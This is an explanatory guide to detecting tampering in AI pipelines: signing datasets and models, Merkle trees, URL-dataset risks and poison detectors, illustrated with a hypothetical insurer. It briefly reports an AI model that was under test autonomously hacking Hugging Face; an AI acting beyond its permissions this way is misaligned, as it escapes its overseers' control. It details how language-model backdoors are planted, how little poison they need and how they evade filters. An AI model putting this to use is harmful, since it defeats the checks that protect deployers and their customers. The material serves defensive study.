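# Data integrity checks for AI pipelines: detecting tampering with training data, models and guardrails in customer-owned systems

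## What is checked in an AI pipeline, and what does owning the stack mean?

Data integrity checks for AI pipelines test whether anyone has tampered with the data, model files or settings behind an AI system. A pipeline is the series of steps from raw data to a running service. People collect and clean records (curation), train a model on them (training) and put the model to work (deployment). Each step takes in and produces stored items, such as datasets, model weights and settings files, which security engineers call artefacts. An artefact has integrity if nobody has altered it without authorisation since a stated reference point.

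Much of the method comes from ordinary software security, where publishers have long signed their programs so that users can detect a doctored copy. AI makes the job harder because a model learns its behaviour from data. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, points out that whoever can manipulate the data can also manipulate the logic of the system. A reviewer can read a suspicious program line by line, but a model is a file of millions or billions of numbers, and reading them does not reveal what the model will do with a particular input. An AI pipeline also has more parts to check. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), joint guidance from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) and partner agencies, covers data, models, software,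 hardware and third-party services.

### One insurer, seven artefacts

A hypothetical insurer wants a model to read incoming claims and recommend whether to pay them or refer them to a person. Its raw claims are 100,000 past claims records. Most come from its own claims system, and an outside data supplier typed up the rest from paper. To make the cleaned dataset, staff remove names and duplicates, correct obvious errors and label each record with the right decision.

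The insurer downloads an open-weight model, one whose weight files (which hold the numbers the model has learned) anyone can download and run. This base model already has a general command of language from pretraining, a long first phase of training on a huge body of mostly public text. The insurer then fine-tunes the model by training it further on the cleaned claims, and saves the result as a new set of weights.

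The download also contains a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. It is easy to overlook because it is tiny compared with the weights, but it runs on every request. To deploy the model, the insurer copies the weights and the template to rented servers and writes a system prompt, the standing instructions placed before each conversation. It also puts a guardrail service in front of the model. A guardrail is a filter or set of rules outside the main model that blocks or changes inputs, outputs or actions. Its configuration might include a rule that every payment above a certain sum goes to a human.

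Tampering with any of the seven could lead to the same result, a payment that the insurer should have referred. Someone could relabel records, swap the weights, add a line to the template or the system prompt, or raise the sum in the guardrail rule. The insurer could not tell from the payment alone which of these had happened.

The artefacts also change for good reasons. Cleaning is meant to alter the raw claims, and fine-tuning is meant to alter the weights, so every authorised change needs a new reference point. For data, the NSA guidance recommends signing the original version and having each person who revises it sign the revision. For models, OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, recommends signing during training and verifying the signature when the model is uploaded to a model hub (a site that distributes models), selected for deployment or used as the input to another model.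 The insurer's fine-tuning is an example of the last case, so the insurer should check the base model before training and sign its own weights afterwards.

### Digests, signatures and attestations

A digest is the short, fixed-length output of a cryptographic hash function. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and changing any bit of the input changes the digest. Under SHA-256, a common hash function, the digest of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3. With a full stop added to the sentence, it begins ef537f25. The digest of the insurer's 100,000 records would also change if someone altered one payout from 1,900 to 7,900. The insurer computes the digest of the cleaned dataset on the day it approves the file, computes it again just before training and compares the two. A mismatch shows that the file has changed, but not which record changed or whether the change did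 any harm.

If a digest is stored on the same server as the file, an intruder can replace both. A digital signature makes this tampering detectable. The signer uses a private key, which only the signer holds, to compute a signature from the digest, and others can check it with the matching public key. The intruder can compute a new digest for the changed file but cannot produce the signer's signature for it.

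Models usually consist of several files, so *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry project Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing a single manifest that lists each file's digest. The recipient first validates the manifest's signature, then recomputes the digest of every file on disk and checks that they all match their entries.

An attestation is a signed statement about how an artefact was made or what software is running. The insurer's might record that training script D produced the model with digest A from the base model with digest B and the dataset with digest C. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes the layers of a widely used format. The innermost layer names the artefacts and their digests, an envelope around it carries the signature, and an outer bundle holds the certificate or public key that a recipient needs to check the signature. Because the statement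 includes digests, nobody can reuse it for a different model.

### Four questions that people run together

Checks in an AI pipeline address four questions: whether the artefact is unchanged, who issued it, how its maker produced it, and whether it behaves as intended. A "verified" badge on a download page could refer to any of these, and passing one check establishes very little about the others. These questions follow the forms of claim that CoSAI sets out: that a model has a certain digest, that it came from a certain process with certain inputs, or that it has a certain property. Each claim ends with "as attested by identity A", which identifies the issuer.

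If the reference digest is sound, comparing digests shows with practical certainty whether the artefact has changed. Checking who issued it takes more care, because an attacker can put a valid signature on a malicious file using their own key. The recipient therefore has to know in advance whose signature to expect. IBM, which still calls its model signing experimental, tells users to confirm that the signature belongs to one particular IBM address.

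Customers have to rely on the maker's statement about how a model was produced. A signature ties the statement to its author and stops others from changing it undetected, but the author may be mistaken or lying. In CoSAI's scheme, consumers respond to a false claim by trusting its author less from then on, which is reasonable but happens after the damage.

How a model behaves is a separate question that cryptography cannot answer. A developer can sign a test score so that nobody can inflate it later, but the score still covers only the inputs in the test. A failed integrity check also doesn't prove that the model's behaviour has changed. If an employee corrects a spelling mistake in the system prompt without permission, the prompt fails its check even though the model behaves exactly as before.

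### How a correctly signed model can be poisoned

Poisoning is interference with what a model learns. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the reference taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes data poisoning, in which the attacker controls part of the training data, from model poisoning, in which the attacker directly controls the model's parameters. According to NCSC-NZ, some attacks aim to degrade the model overall, others to add a bias or impair its handling of one category, and others to plant a backdoor.

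A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. An insurer's backdoored claims model might judge every ordinary claim correctly but approve any claim that contains a certain phrase. The insurer could test the model on thousands of past claims and see nothing wrong, since none of them contains the phrase.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* how such a backdoor can reach a model whose developer is honest. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text, with poisoned documents making up 0.1% of the total. Then, as an honest developer would, they put each model through three further rounds of training on clean data to turn it into an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The backdoor survived all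 three rounds. When the trigger was present, the largest agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests. On an ordinary set of command-line tasks, the poisoned agents produced it in 0.0% of samples. Ability tests did not reveal the poisoning either. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks and the clean one 58.3%.

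If this developer had signed the finished model, the signature would verify, because the developer did issue the file and it has not changed since. A complete and truthful attestation of the training process would also verify, because it would record the digest of the web corpus, and the poison was already in the corpus when anyone first computed that digest. The model would still be dangerous, even though three of the four questions had correct and reassuring answers.

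The 92.7% is the best case for the attacker. With a different type of trigger, the same size of model reached 10.5%, and with the stronger trigger, the smallest model reached 13.1%. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, an attacker would also have to get 100 million tokens into a corpus of 100 billion. But success rose with model size in every configuration, and the attack still had some success on the largest model at a rate of 0.0005%, or about half a million tokens. Vassilev and colleagues write that a trigger must be rare in the normal operating environment so that it does not arouse suspicion, but the more effective trigger here was ordinary-looking text that could appear on the target's machines without the attacker putting it there. Whether such a backdoor would survive fine-tuning on insurance claims is an open question, so the insurer would be unwise to count on its own training to remove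 it.

### What the customer can reach

How many of these checks a customer can run depends on who operates the system. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) describes a range of operating models. With a finished application, such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot, the provider runs everything and the customer adjusts some options. On a managed platform, such as AWS Bedrock or Google Vertex AI, the provider runs the model, while the customer picks it from a catalogue, may fine-tune it and builds an application around it. With rented infrastructure, the provider supplies computing power, storage and networking, while the customer installs a model and manages the operating system, the model-serving software, the guardrails and the monitoring. A company that uses its own hardware is also responsible for the computing power, storage and networking.

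For the insurer's artefacts the division comes out roughly as follows, though products and contracts differ.

| Artefact | Finished application | Managed platform | Rented infrastructure | Own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw claims and cleaned dataset | Customer controls its own copy only | Customer controls the contents; provider stores the upload | Customer can inspect and change | Customer can inspect and change |
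| Base model | Out of reach | Customer can choose and test it, but rarely sees the files | Customer can inspect and change | Customer can inspect and change |
| Fine-tuned weights | Provider holds them, if the product offers fine-tuning | Customer chooses the data; provider usually holds the files | Customer can inspect and change | Customer can inspect and change |
| Chat template | Out of reach | Usually out of reach | Customer can inspect and change | Customer can inspect and change |
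| System prompt | Application's developer writes it | Customer writes it | Customer writes it | Customer writes it |
| Guardrail configuration | Provider sets it, with some options for the customer | Provider's basic filters, plus the customer's own | Customer sets it | Customer sets it |
| Servers and storage | Provider | Provider | Provider | Customer |

For integrity checks, owning the stack means controlling the data, the model, the application and the guardrails, on rented or own hardware. The two right-hand columns describe this arrangement, and the insurer is in the first of them. The practical benefit is access to the model's files. On its rented servers, the insurer can compute the digest of the weight file that the serving software is about to load. On a managed platform, it could send test questions to the model, but it could not read the weight file to compute its digest and would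 have to accept the provider's attestation instead.

The drawback is that nobody else runs the checks by default, regardless of who is contractually accountable for them. Owning a model also doesn't reveal how it was made. The insurer holds a complete copy of the base model but may know almost nothing about the text its developer trained it on. Few companies fit one column neatly, as CoSAI acknowledges. If the insurer bought its guardrail as a managed service, it would own the whole stack except the component meant to catch the model's mistakes.

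### Who could tamper

Gan and Ghodsi consider outside attackers who intercept a file in transit, tamper with files on the user's own storage or take over a model hub. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a very large hub, confirmed an attack by an AI agent, as Fadilpašić reported in *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'* (2026). CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) attributed the attack to a model that OpenAI was testing and that had acted on its own. A break-in does not mean that anyone altered a model. But a user who checks the maker's signature need not rely on the hub's security, because an attacker who controls the hub but lacks the maker's key cannot change a signed file unnoticed.

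A data supplier can tamper with records without breaking in. The firm that types up the insurer's paper claims, or one dishonest typist there, can alter records before delivery, and the digest will then match the altered file. NCSC-NZ states that hashes and signatures verify data against its source and do not cover changes made before publication. The insurer has to examine the records themselves to detect this tampering.

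A model publisher is in the same position and has more room to hide things. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. Downloads overstate the number of victims, since some people never open what they download. In the main campaign, the publisher hid a Windows trojan at the end of the model file and later altered the chat template so that the model would print the command that unpacks it. Someone who had recorded the early version's digest would have noticed the change, but that version already held the trojan. Five in over three million is a very low rate, though it includes only what the scan could recognise, and a backdoor of the sort that Hu and colleagues trained into their models adds no foreign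 code to the file.

The remaining threat is an insider. Gan and Ghodsi cite an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, who sabotaged the company's internal models. CoSAI notes that a malicious employee could alter a model between the end of training and its publication, so it wants models signed as early as possible. An insider with administrator rights is the hardest case for a company that owns its stack, because the same person may be able to change the file, update the recorded digest to match and switch off the alarm. The insurer can split these powers by keeping the signing key from administrators and, as the NSA guidance recommends for data, logging changes in a signed ledger that accepts new entries but no edits, so that no single party can rewrite the history undetected. If it rents servers, it also has to treat the provider's administrators as insiders.

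## How can a dataset's origin and contents be verified?

To verify a dataset, an organisation has to know where its records came from and show that nobody has changed them since without permission. The fullest official advice is the May 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partner agencies, which covers three risks. The first is in the data supply chain, where data collected by someone else may contain bad material. The second is maliciously modified data, meaning poisoning and similar tampering. The third is data drift, in which live inputs gradually come to differ from the data the model learned from.

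The symptoms of drift can resemble those of an attack. The agencies' rule of thumb is that a slow decline in performance is more likely to be drift, and an abrupt one is more likely to be an attack. That may help with crude poisoning, but it would not have helped with the backdoored models that Hu and colleagues trained, which scored about the same as clean models on ordinary tests.

Much of the advice concerns data entering the organisation. The insurer should prefer authoritative sources, record where each batch came from, check it as far as it can for malicious or inaccurate material, and sign it on arrival. It should then store each lasting change as a new, documented entry. Before a training run, it should check the database's certificate and, if the check fails, abort the run and audit the whole database. The agencies also want signatures that a future quantum computer could not forge.

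One suggestion is to ask suppliers to certify that their data is free from known compromised data. The word "known" makes this a weak promise, because a supplier that has never checked its data can sign it honestly.

### One signature for eight records

The simplest dataset manifest is a signed list of file digests, and some publishers already supply the digests. *Public Battery Field Data* (2026) gathered 7,209 files from 37 public releases. The hosts had published digests for 5,935 of the files, and all of them matched. For the rest, the paper recorded its own digests, so later users can confirm that they have the same version it gathered, but not that the publisher released that version. In *File checksums*, jwkirchenbauer asked on Hugging Face for a list of one dataset's digests, and a staff member replied that the storage name of each large file is already its SHA-256 digest.

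To find out which claim has changed, the insurer has to hash each record separately. It must first standardize the order of the fields and the format of dates and sums, because 1900 and 1,900.00 are the same payout but have different digests. The insurer then has 100,000 digests to look after, which a Merkle tree can combine into one.

Take eight claims, r1 to r8. H is the hash function, and the sign ‖ means that two digests are placed end to end.

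1. Hash each claim: h1 = H(r1), h2 = H(r2), and so on up to h8.
2. Hash the digests in pairs: h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2), and likewise h34, h56 and h78.
3. Pair the results again: h1234 = H(h12 ‖ h34) and h5678 = H(h56 ‖ h78).
4. Hash the last pair to get the root: H(h1234 ‖ h5678).
5. Sign the root, together with the dataset's name, its version and the number of records.

Suppose an auditor holds only the signed root and wants to check claim 6. The insurer sends the claim and three digests (h5, h78 and h1234) without revealing the other seven claims. The auditor hashes the claim to get h6, combines it with h5 to get h56, combines that with h78 to get h5678, and combines h1234 with the result to get the root. If this root matches the signed one, claim 6 is the one the insurer signed. If someone has changed the payout, the calculation gives a different root, and they would have to break the hash function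 to find false digests that produce the signed root.

The auditor needs one digest for each level of the tree above the records. The number of levels is the base-2 logarithm of the number of records, rounded up, so the auditor needs 3 digests for eight claims, 17 for 100,000 (544 bytes with SHA-256) and 30 for a billion. If the insurer keeps the whole tree, it can also find an altered claim quickly by starting at the root and following whichever branch no longer matches.

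Such a proof shows that claim 6 belongs to the dataset, but not that the dataset contains nothing extra. To rule out additions, the insurer has to rebuild the root from all the records, which it should do before training anyway. The software should hash records and pairs of digests with different prefixes, so that nobody can pass off a pair of digests as a record. The insurer should also add a secret random value to each claim before hashing, because short claims are easy to guess and someone who obtained a digest could otherwise try likely claims until one matched.

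A Merkle root is hard to check during training because it depends on the order of the records, and training normally reads them in random order, often mixing several sources. Gan and Ghodsi instead use a lattice hash, which adds the record digests together so that any order gives the same total. Their software keeps a running total for each supplier as the records pass through, then compares it with the total that the supplier signed. In their tests on 50,000 small images and about 40,000 short texts, storing a digest for every record increased the size of the data by 6.5% and 5%, respectively. With small batches, authentication took 13% of the data-processing time for the images and 5% for the texts, compared with 41% and 76% on an ordinary processor. However, the total is complete only after a full pass through the data, so the model may already have trained on an altered record by the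 time a mismatch appears.

### Following the data through cleaning

When staff remove a name from a claim, the claim's digest changes. Deleting a duplicate moves every later claim up one place, which changes how claims are paired in the tree. The root of the cleaned dataset will therefore never match the one the supplier signed, and the insurer cannot tell from the mismatch alone whether its own staff or an intruder made the changes.

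A file's digest is not a reliable check on the text extracted from it, as *RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026) shows. The team reduced 1.96 billion captures of web pages and PDFs from German academic sites to 122 million unique texts, and identified each text by a digest of the extracted words. About 2.4 million texts were exact duplicates even though they came from PDFs with different bytes. When the team later downloaded a sample of PDFs again, the files whose bytes had not changed yielded the stored text only 36% of the time, because the text-recognition software does not always produce the same text from the same page. An insurer that scans paper claims could have the same problem, so it should keep digests of both the scans and the text.

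Recording each transformation repairs the chain. *Auditing Collector-Generated Graduation Labels on Pump.fun* (2026), a study of cryptocurrency data, comes with a good working example. For each file, its manifest lists the name, size and digest, the script that produced the file, the script's own digest, the digests of the inputs and the time of creation. A separate list of digests covers the manifest itself, because adding the manifest's own digest to the manifest would change that digest.

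For the insurer, with letters standing for the signed roots, the chain might look like this:

| Step | Input | Output | How someone else can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive the claims | Supplier's delivery and the insurer's own export | A | Verify the supplier's signature; compare a sample with the paper originals |
| Remove names and duplicates by script | A | B | Run the script again; account for every deleted record |
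| Correct obvious errors by hand | B | C | Read the list of corrections and who signed them |
| Label each claim | C | D | Verify the labellers' signatures; have someone else label a sample |

A checker starts at dataset D and works backwards. Each step's input must be the previous step's output, and each step needs a valid signature from someone authorized to make that change. If an intruder edits the data between steps, the digest of one step's output won't match the digest of the next step's input.

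Rerunning a script is the strongest of these checks, but it requires the script to give the same output every time. For example, repeated exports of *TEMPLAR Wales* (2026), a dataset of Welsh settlements, from frozen inputs produced tables with identical hashes. Human labelling and the text recognition that Idahl and colleagues used are not reproducible in this way, so the insurer has to keep the output of those steps and rely on the signature of whoever produced it.

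Even a perfect chain shows only that a certain script turned A into B. If the script removes duplicates and also quietly drops every rejected claim from one repair shop, the records will still match. Somebody has to read the script, which is much less work than reading 100,000 claims.

The insurer also has to specify which version of the dataset it means. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) lists two kinds of permanent identifier for its data: a version DOI, which leads to one frozen state, and a concept DOI, which leads to the latest. A training job that fetches the latest version could pick up data that nobody at the insurer has approved, so its settings should name both the version and the root. Proving afterwards that a model was trained on dataset D is a separate problem.

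### Datasets that are lists of web addresses

Some large datasets contain only web addresses with captions or other notes, not the images or pages themselves. Publishers do this because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Each user downloads the contents, perhaps years after anyone reviewed them, and whoever controls the address at that time decides what the user gets.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that this was a real weakness. Domain names lapse when their owners stop paying, and a new owner can put anything at the old addresses. The researchers estimated that control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images, would cost $60 a year. In a local simulation, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and made the trained model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. They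 also bought some lapsed domains, served no images from them and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. They looked for signs that anyone had already poisoned a dataset this way and found none.

Their remedy was to publish a digest of each image next to its address, so that the download tool can discard any image that has changed. Six datasets adopted it, and the researchers added a checking option to img2dataset, the most popular download tool. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper still had no digests. Two older collections of face images had them, but of the six most popular download scripts for each collection, only one verified them.

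LAION (2024), the nonprofit behind several of the affected datasets, confirms that it computed digests in March 2023 because of this research. Carlini and colleagues say these were SHA-256, but LAION names MD5 and SHA-1, two older functions for which researchers can construct two different files with the same digest. Even with these functions, someone who buys a lapsed domain could not create a file that matches the digest of an image somebody else made. But whoever supplied the original image could have prepared a harmful one with the same digest in advance, so SHA-256 is the better choice.

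Exact checking also discards a lot of data. When Carlini and colleagues downloaded a 2018 dataset again in 2023, 2.9 million of its 3.3 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original digests. Websites resize and re-encode images for ordinary reasons, and either change produces a different cryptographic hash. A perceptual hash tolerates small visual changes and would keep more of the images, but an attacker can craft an image to defeat it. The user has to discard most of the images that are still online or accept images that nobody has reviewed.

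The practice continues. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) describes a crawl of addresses from DataComp, a large image collection. By April 2026 the crawl had fetched 76.1% of the addresses it tried and obtained usable images from 39.6%. Most of the images rejected after fetching were too small. These figures measure whether images were available, not whether they were the right ones. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, still warns about expired domains.

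Idahl and colleagues also released their dataset as an index of addresses, because it is unclear under European law whether they may redistribute the texts. They included text digests and a tool that checks each download against them, so users can detect that a page has changed but can't recover the original from the digest. In their own test in August 2026, the tool could still download 36% of the web pages and 40% of the PDFs, and it reproduced the stored text exactly for only 5% and 8%, respectively. Older pages were less likely to be available, with 75% remaining from the June 2025 crawl but only 19% from February 2013.

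Hosting the files avoids the problem. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) keeps its own copies of its images, which it can do because its maintainers understand them to be in the public domain. If the insurer wants to add public photographs of damaged cars, it should look for a dataset that includes the image files. If it has to use a list of links, the NSA guidance calls for a digest check at download and for curators to fetch the contents again periodically and remove or flag anything that has changed.

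### When the original was already bad

A matching digest does not show that the data was clean when the reference digest was recorded. In 2024, LAION removed 2,236 links from its hashed dataset after matching them against child-protection organisations' lists of suspected abuse images. Many of the links were probably dead by then, but an image that was still online and unchanged would have passed the digest check. The digests did help with the clean-up, because LAION could compare them with the lists without opening any images.

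Snapshots of pages that the public can edit can also capture malicious edits before other editors reverse them. Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could get into 6.5% of the articles in an English Wikipedia snapshot, though account blocks and limits on editing would probably keep a real attacker below that figure. An edit that gets in stays in the snapshot permanently, and checking the snapshot's digest won't reveal it. The better defence is to delay the final version so that it can include trusted moderators' corrections. The researchers estimated that editors reverse about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day.

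A general web crawl has no reviewed original to compare it with. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that 3.4% of 181,857 pages scanned from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, contained comments. Anyone allowed to comment on such a page can add text to it without breaking into the site. The agencies suggest trusting material more when it appears on many different sites, and advise organisations that cannot do the necessary checking to avoid crawled data for now. The insurer doesn't crawl the web, but the developer of its base model very likely did.

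A digest can't show whether a dataset's contents are true, so that needs a separate check. *Binary Deletion Channel Capacity to Within One Hundredth of a Bit* (2026), a mathematics paper with 98.9 gigabytes of supporting files, comes with digests for the files and a separate program that checks the calculations. Insurance claims have no such program, but the insurer still has the paper originals of the records that the supplier typed up. Suppose there are 20,000 of these records and a dishonest typist altered 100. If staff compare a random 500 with the originals, they have about a 92% chance of catching at least one altered record. If the typist altered only ten, the chance falls to about 22%. Staff will also find honest typing errors, and they can't tell from a single wrong payout whether it was a mistake or tampering. The insurer can also search the records for statistical signs of poisoning,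 though that method has its own error rates.

### Insiders who can change both the data and the manifest

If an administrator can both edit the claims and sign a new manifest, the altered dataset will pass every check described so far. Neither scheme above was designed for this case, because Gan and Ghodsi assume that the provider signs honestly, and the digests that Carlini and colleagues recommend depend on an honest maintainer.

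The usual answer is separation of duties, which means that no one person can complete a change alone. At the insurer, a data engineer could prepare the dataset but not sign it. A claims manager would review the recorded changes, compare a sample with the paper records and sign the root with a key that administrators cannot copy because it is held in a hardware device. The training job would reject any dataset without that signature. Someone other than the engineer has to control the job's settings, including the public key used to check the signature, or the engineer could substitute their own key.

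An append-only log of changes can also use a Merkle tree, which lets an outsider detect any rewriting. Carlini and colleagues propose dataset logs modelled on certificate transparency, a system for publicly recording the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, 2021), the standard for that system, uses Merkle trees and includes consistency proofs, which show that a log has only grown. Suppose the entries in the eight-record tree are now dataset approvals, and the insurer's auditor saved the root, h1234, when there were four of them. There are now eight, so the insurer sends the auditor h5678 and the new signed root. The auditor hashes h1234 ‖ h5678 and compares the result with the new root. If an administrator has since rewritten approval 2, the new tree was built on a different h1234, and the auditor's result will not match the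 new root.

The same kind of log can expose a dataset maintainer who gives different customers different versions, if the customers compare roots. It cannot expose a bad change made before approval, and it doesn't help if the engineer and the manager collude or if the manager signs without checking. A small insurer may not have enough staff to divide the work, but it can still send each signed root to its auditor on the day of signing, so that at least one copy is out of the administrator's reach.

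## Can poisoned records be found before training?

A digest cannot reveal that a record was poisoned before the first digest was taken, so the insurer has to check the records themselves, and detectors can help. They work well on poisoned records that share an odd word or contradict the rest of the data, but poorly on those written to look ordinary. A detector's recall is the share of poisoned records it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean records it wrongly flags.

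### What each detector looks for

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a passage, and perplexity filters remove the passages that score highest. If the model gives a passage's L tokens the probabilities p1 to pL, the perplexity is exp(−(ln p1 + … + ln pL) / L). A model that gave every token a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20. The filter needs only an existing language model. A claim with a random string of characters in the middle scores much higher than other claims, but a trigger made of ordinary words may not raise the score at all.

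Loss filters flag records with high loss, meaning that the model's prediction is far from the record's label. The insurer would train a model on the claims and then rank them by loss. A claim with the wrong decision should rank high, because thousands of similar claims have the opposite decision. But once the model has learned the backdoor, it predicts the poisoned labels easily, so their loss drops.

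A word-frequency filter counts each word in the suspect dataset and divides by its count in a reference dataset. If a phrase appears in 250 of the insurer's claims and in almost none from an earlier year, it will stand out. This works only if the poisoned records repeat the same wording and the insurer has comparable data that it trusts.

Other detectors use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, calculated so that similar texts get similar lists. Outlier detectors, such as isolation forests, flag records whose embeddings are unlike the rest. Clustering methods search for tight groups, since 250 variations on one poisoned insurance claim may have similar embeddings, but genuine claims from a hailstorm could also form a tight group.

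Spectral signatures are meant to reveal a shift that many poisoned records share but that is too small to notice in any one of them. The method has four steps:

1. Compute an embedding for each record and subtract the average embedding.
2. Find the direction v along which the results vary most.
3. Score each record by (h · v)², where h is its embedding after the subtraction.
4. Remove the records with the highest scores.

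If the poison accounts for much of the variation, the poisoned records get the highest scores. In the insurer's data, the direction of greatest variation might instead separate car claims from house claims, and then the scores would be little help in finding poisoned records.

A newer method, *GradSentry* (2026), computes each record's gradient, the change that training on the record would make to the model's weights, and measures how evenly that change spreads over different directions. The change was spread more evenly for poisoned records than for clean ones across several datasets, attack types and poison rates. Computing a separate gradient for every record can take a lot of memory. The experiments cover only fine-tuning, which is what the insurer does.

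Finally, the insurer can have a language model judge each record against written instructions. A judge can catch things that simple statistics miss, such as a decision that contradicts the facts of the claim. But it can only catch poison that is visible in the meaning of the text, and it usually reads one record at a time. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed in *Homeopathic Learning* why reading records separately is a weakness. A small set of poisoned examples that failed to plant a backdoor when used alone planted a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The clean examples resolved an ambiguity about which feature of the poisoned ones mattered, so the model picked out the trigger. Reading the poisoned examples one at a time could not have revealed this effect.

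### How much poison an attacker needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents could poison a model regardless of the size of its training dataset. Researchers had previously described poisoning attacks by the percentage of the data that the attacker controlled. If attacks did require a fixed percentage, large datasets would be fairly safe, because even 0.1% of a huge corpus is a lot of text to plant.

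They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Three runs of each combination produced 72 models. Each poisoned document had an ordinary opening, then a trigger, then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the finished model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

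The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A rise in perplexity of 50 after the trigger counted as success, and the actual rise exceeded 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one.

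These documents would have been easy to find, since a perplexity filter should readily flag random tokens. The experiment shows how little poison it takes to change a model's behaviour, but not how well an attacker can hide it. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach a model.

The fine-tuning results are closer to the insurer's situation. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. The outcome depended mainly on the number of poisoned records, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 records to 100,000 made little difference. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned records, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 records in total.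 An attacker who got 250 poisoned records into the insurer's data would have several times that number.

### Looking for 250 records among 100,000

Suppose 250 of the insurer's 100,000 claims (0.25%) are poisoned. Staff could read a random sample. The chance that a sample of n claims includes at least one poisoned claim is about 1 − (1 − 0.0025)ⁿ, which reaches 95% when n is about 1,200. A sample of that size includes three poisoned claims on average.

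That is a manageable amount of reading, but it helps only if the reader recognises the poison. If the attacker has labelled a claim "pay" when it should go to a person, the error is visible in the claim itself. An experienced claims handler may well spot it, but may assume a colleague made a mistake. If readers recognise one poisoned claim in ten, the insurer needs a sample of about 12,000 for the same 95% chance.

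An automatic filter can check every claim. A good one might have 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. It would flag 225 of the 250 poisoned claims and miss the other 25, but it would also flag about 4,990 of the 99,750 clean ones. Only about one flagged claim in 23 would be poisoned, because clean claims outnumber poisoned ones by 399 to 1. The false-positive rate would have to fall below about 0.23% for a flagged claim to be more likely poisoned than clean.

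The insurer could delete everything flagged and lose 5% of its clean data. That may be acceptable, but the lost claims will tend to be the unusual ones, which an insurer particularly wants in its training data. If staff review the flagged claims instead, at two minutes each, one person needs more than four working weeks.

The filter also doesn't show whether an attack has taken place. It would flag about 5,000 claims in a clean dataset and about 5,200 in the poisoned one. The insurer could tell these apart only if it knew very precisely how often the filter flags its claims when none are poisoned.

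If a second filter had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, removing every claim that either filter flagged would leave two or three poisoned claims and discard about 9,700 clean ones. In practice, more poisoned claims would probably remain, because those that pass the first filter are the ones that most resemble real claims, so they are more likely than average to pass the second.

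### Would the remaining 25 matter?

For a simple backdoor, 25 poisoned records could be enough. Souly and colleagues fitted curves to their fine-tuning results, where β is the number of poisoned records and n is the size of the dataset. For Llama, the attack's success rate was roughly 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β). In a dataset of 100,000 records, that gives 86% for 250 poisoned records and 66% for 25. For the backdoor that made GPT-3.5 switch to German, the curve (2/n)^(0.9^β) gives almost 100% and 46%. By these estimates, a filter that cut the poisoned records from 250 to 25 would lower the success rate by about a quarter for Llama and about half for GPT-3.5. The researchers warn that other equations could fit the same data, so the figures are rough.

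The number of poisoned records an attack needs also depends on the training settings. In GPT-3.5 runs on 1,000 records, 80% success required 20 poisoned records at first, and 90 after the researchers lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The order of the records mattered too. For Llama, a block of 100 poisoned records at the end of fine-tuning worked very well, but a block of 20 did not.

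*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) examined this range closely using LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional weights. Average attack success was 31% with 15 poisoned records, 79% with 21 and 69% with 22. At these counts, success depended heavily on which records the researchers picked, and some random draws of 22 produced an effective backdoor while others did not. If 25 claims remained, the insurer would therefore need to know which ones as well as how many.

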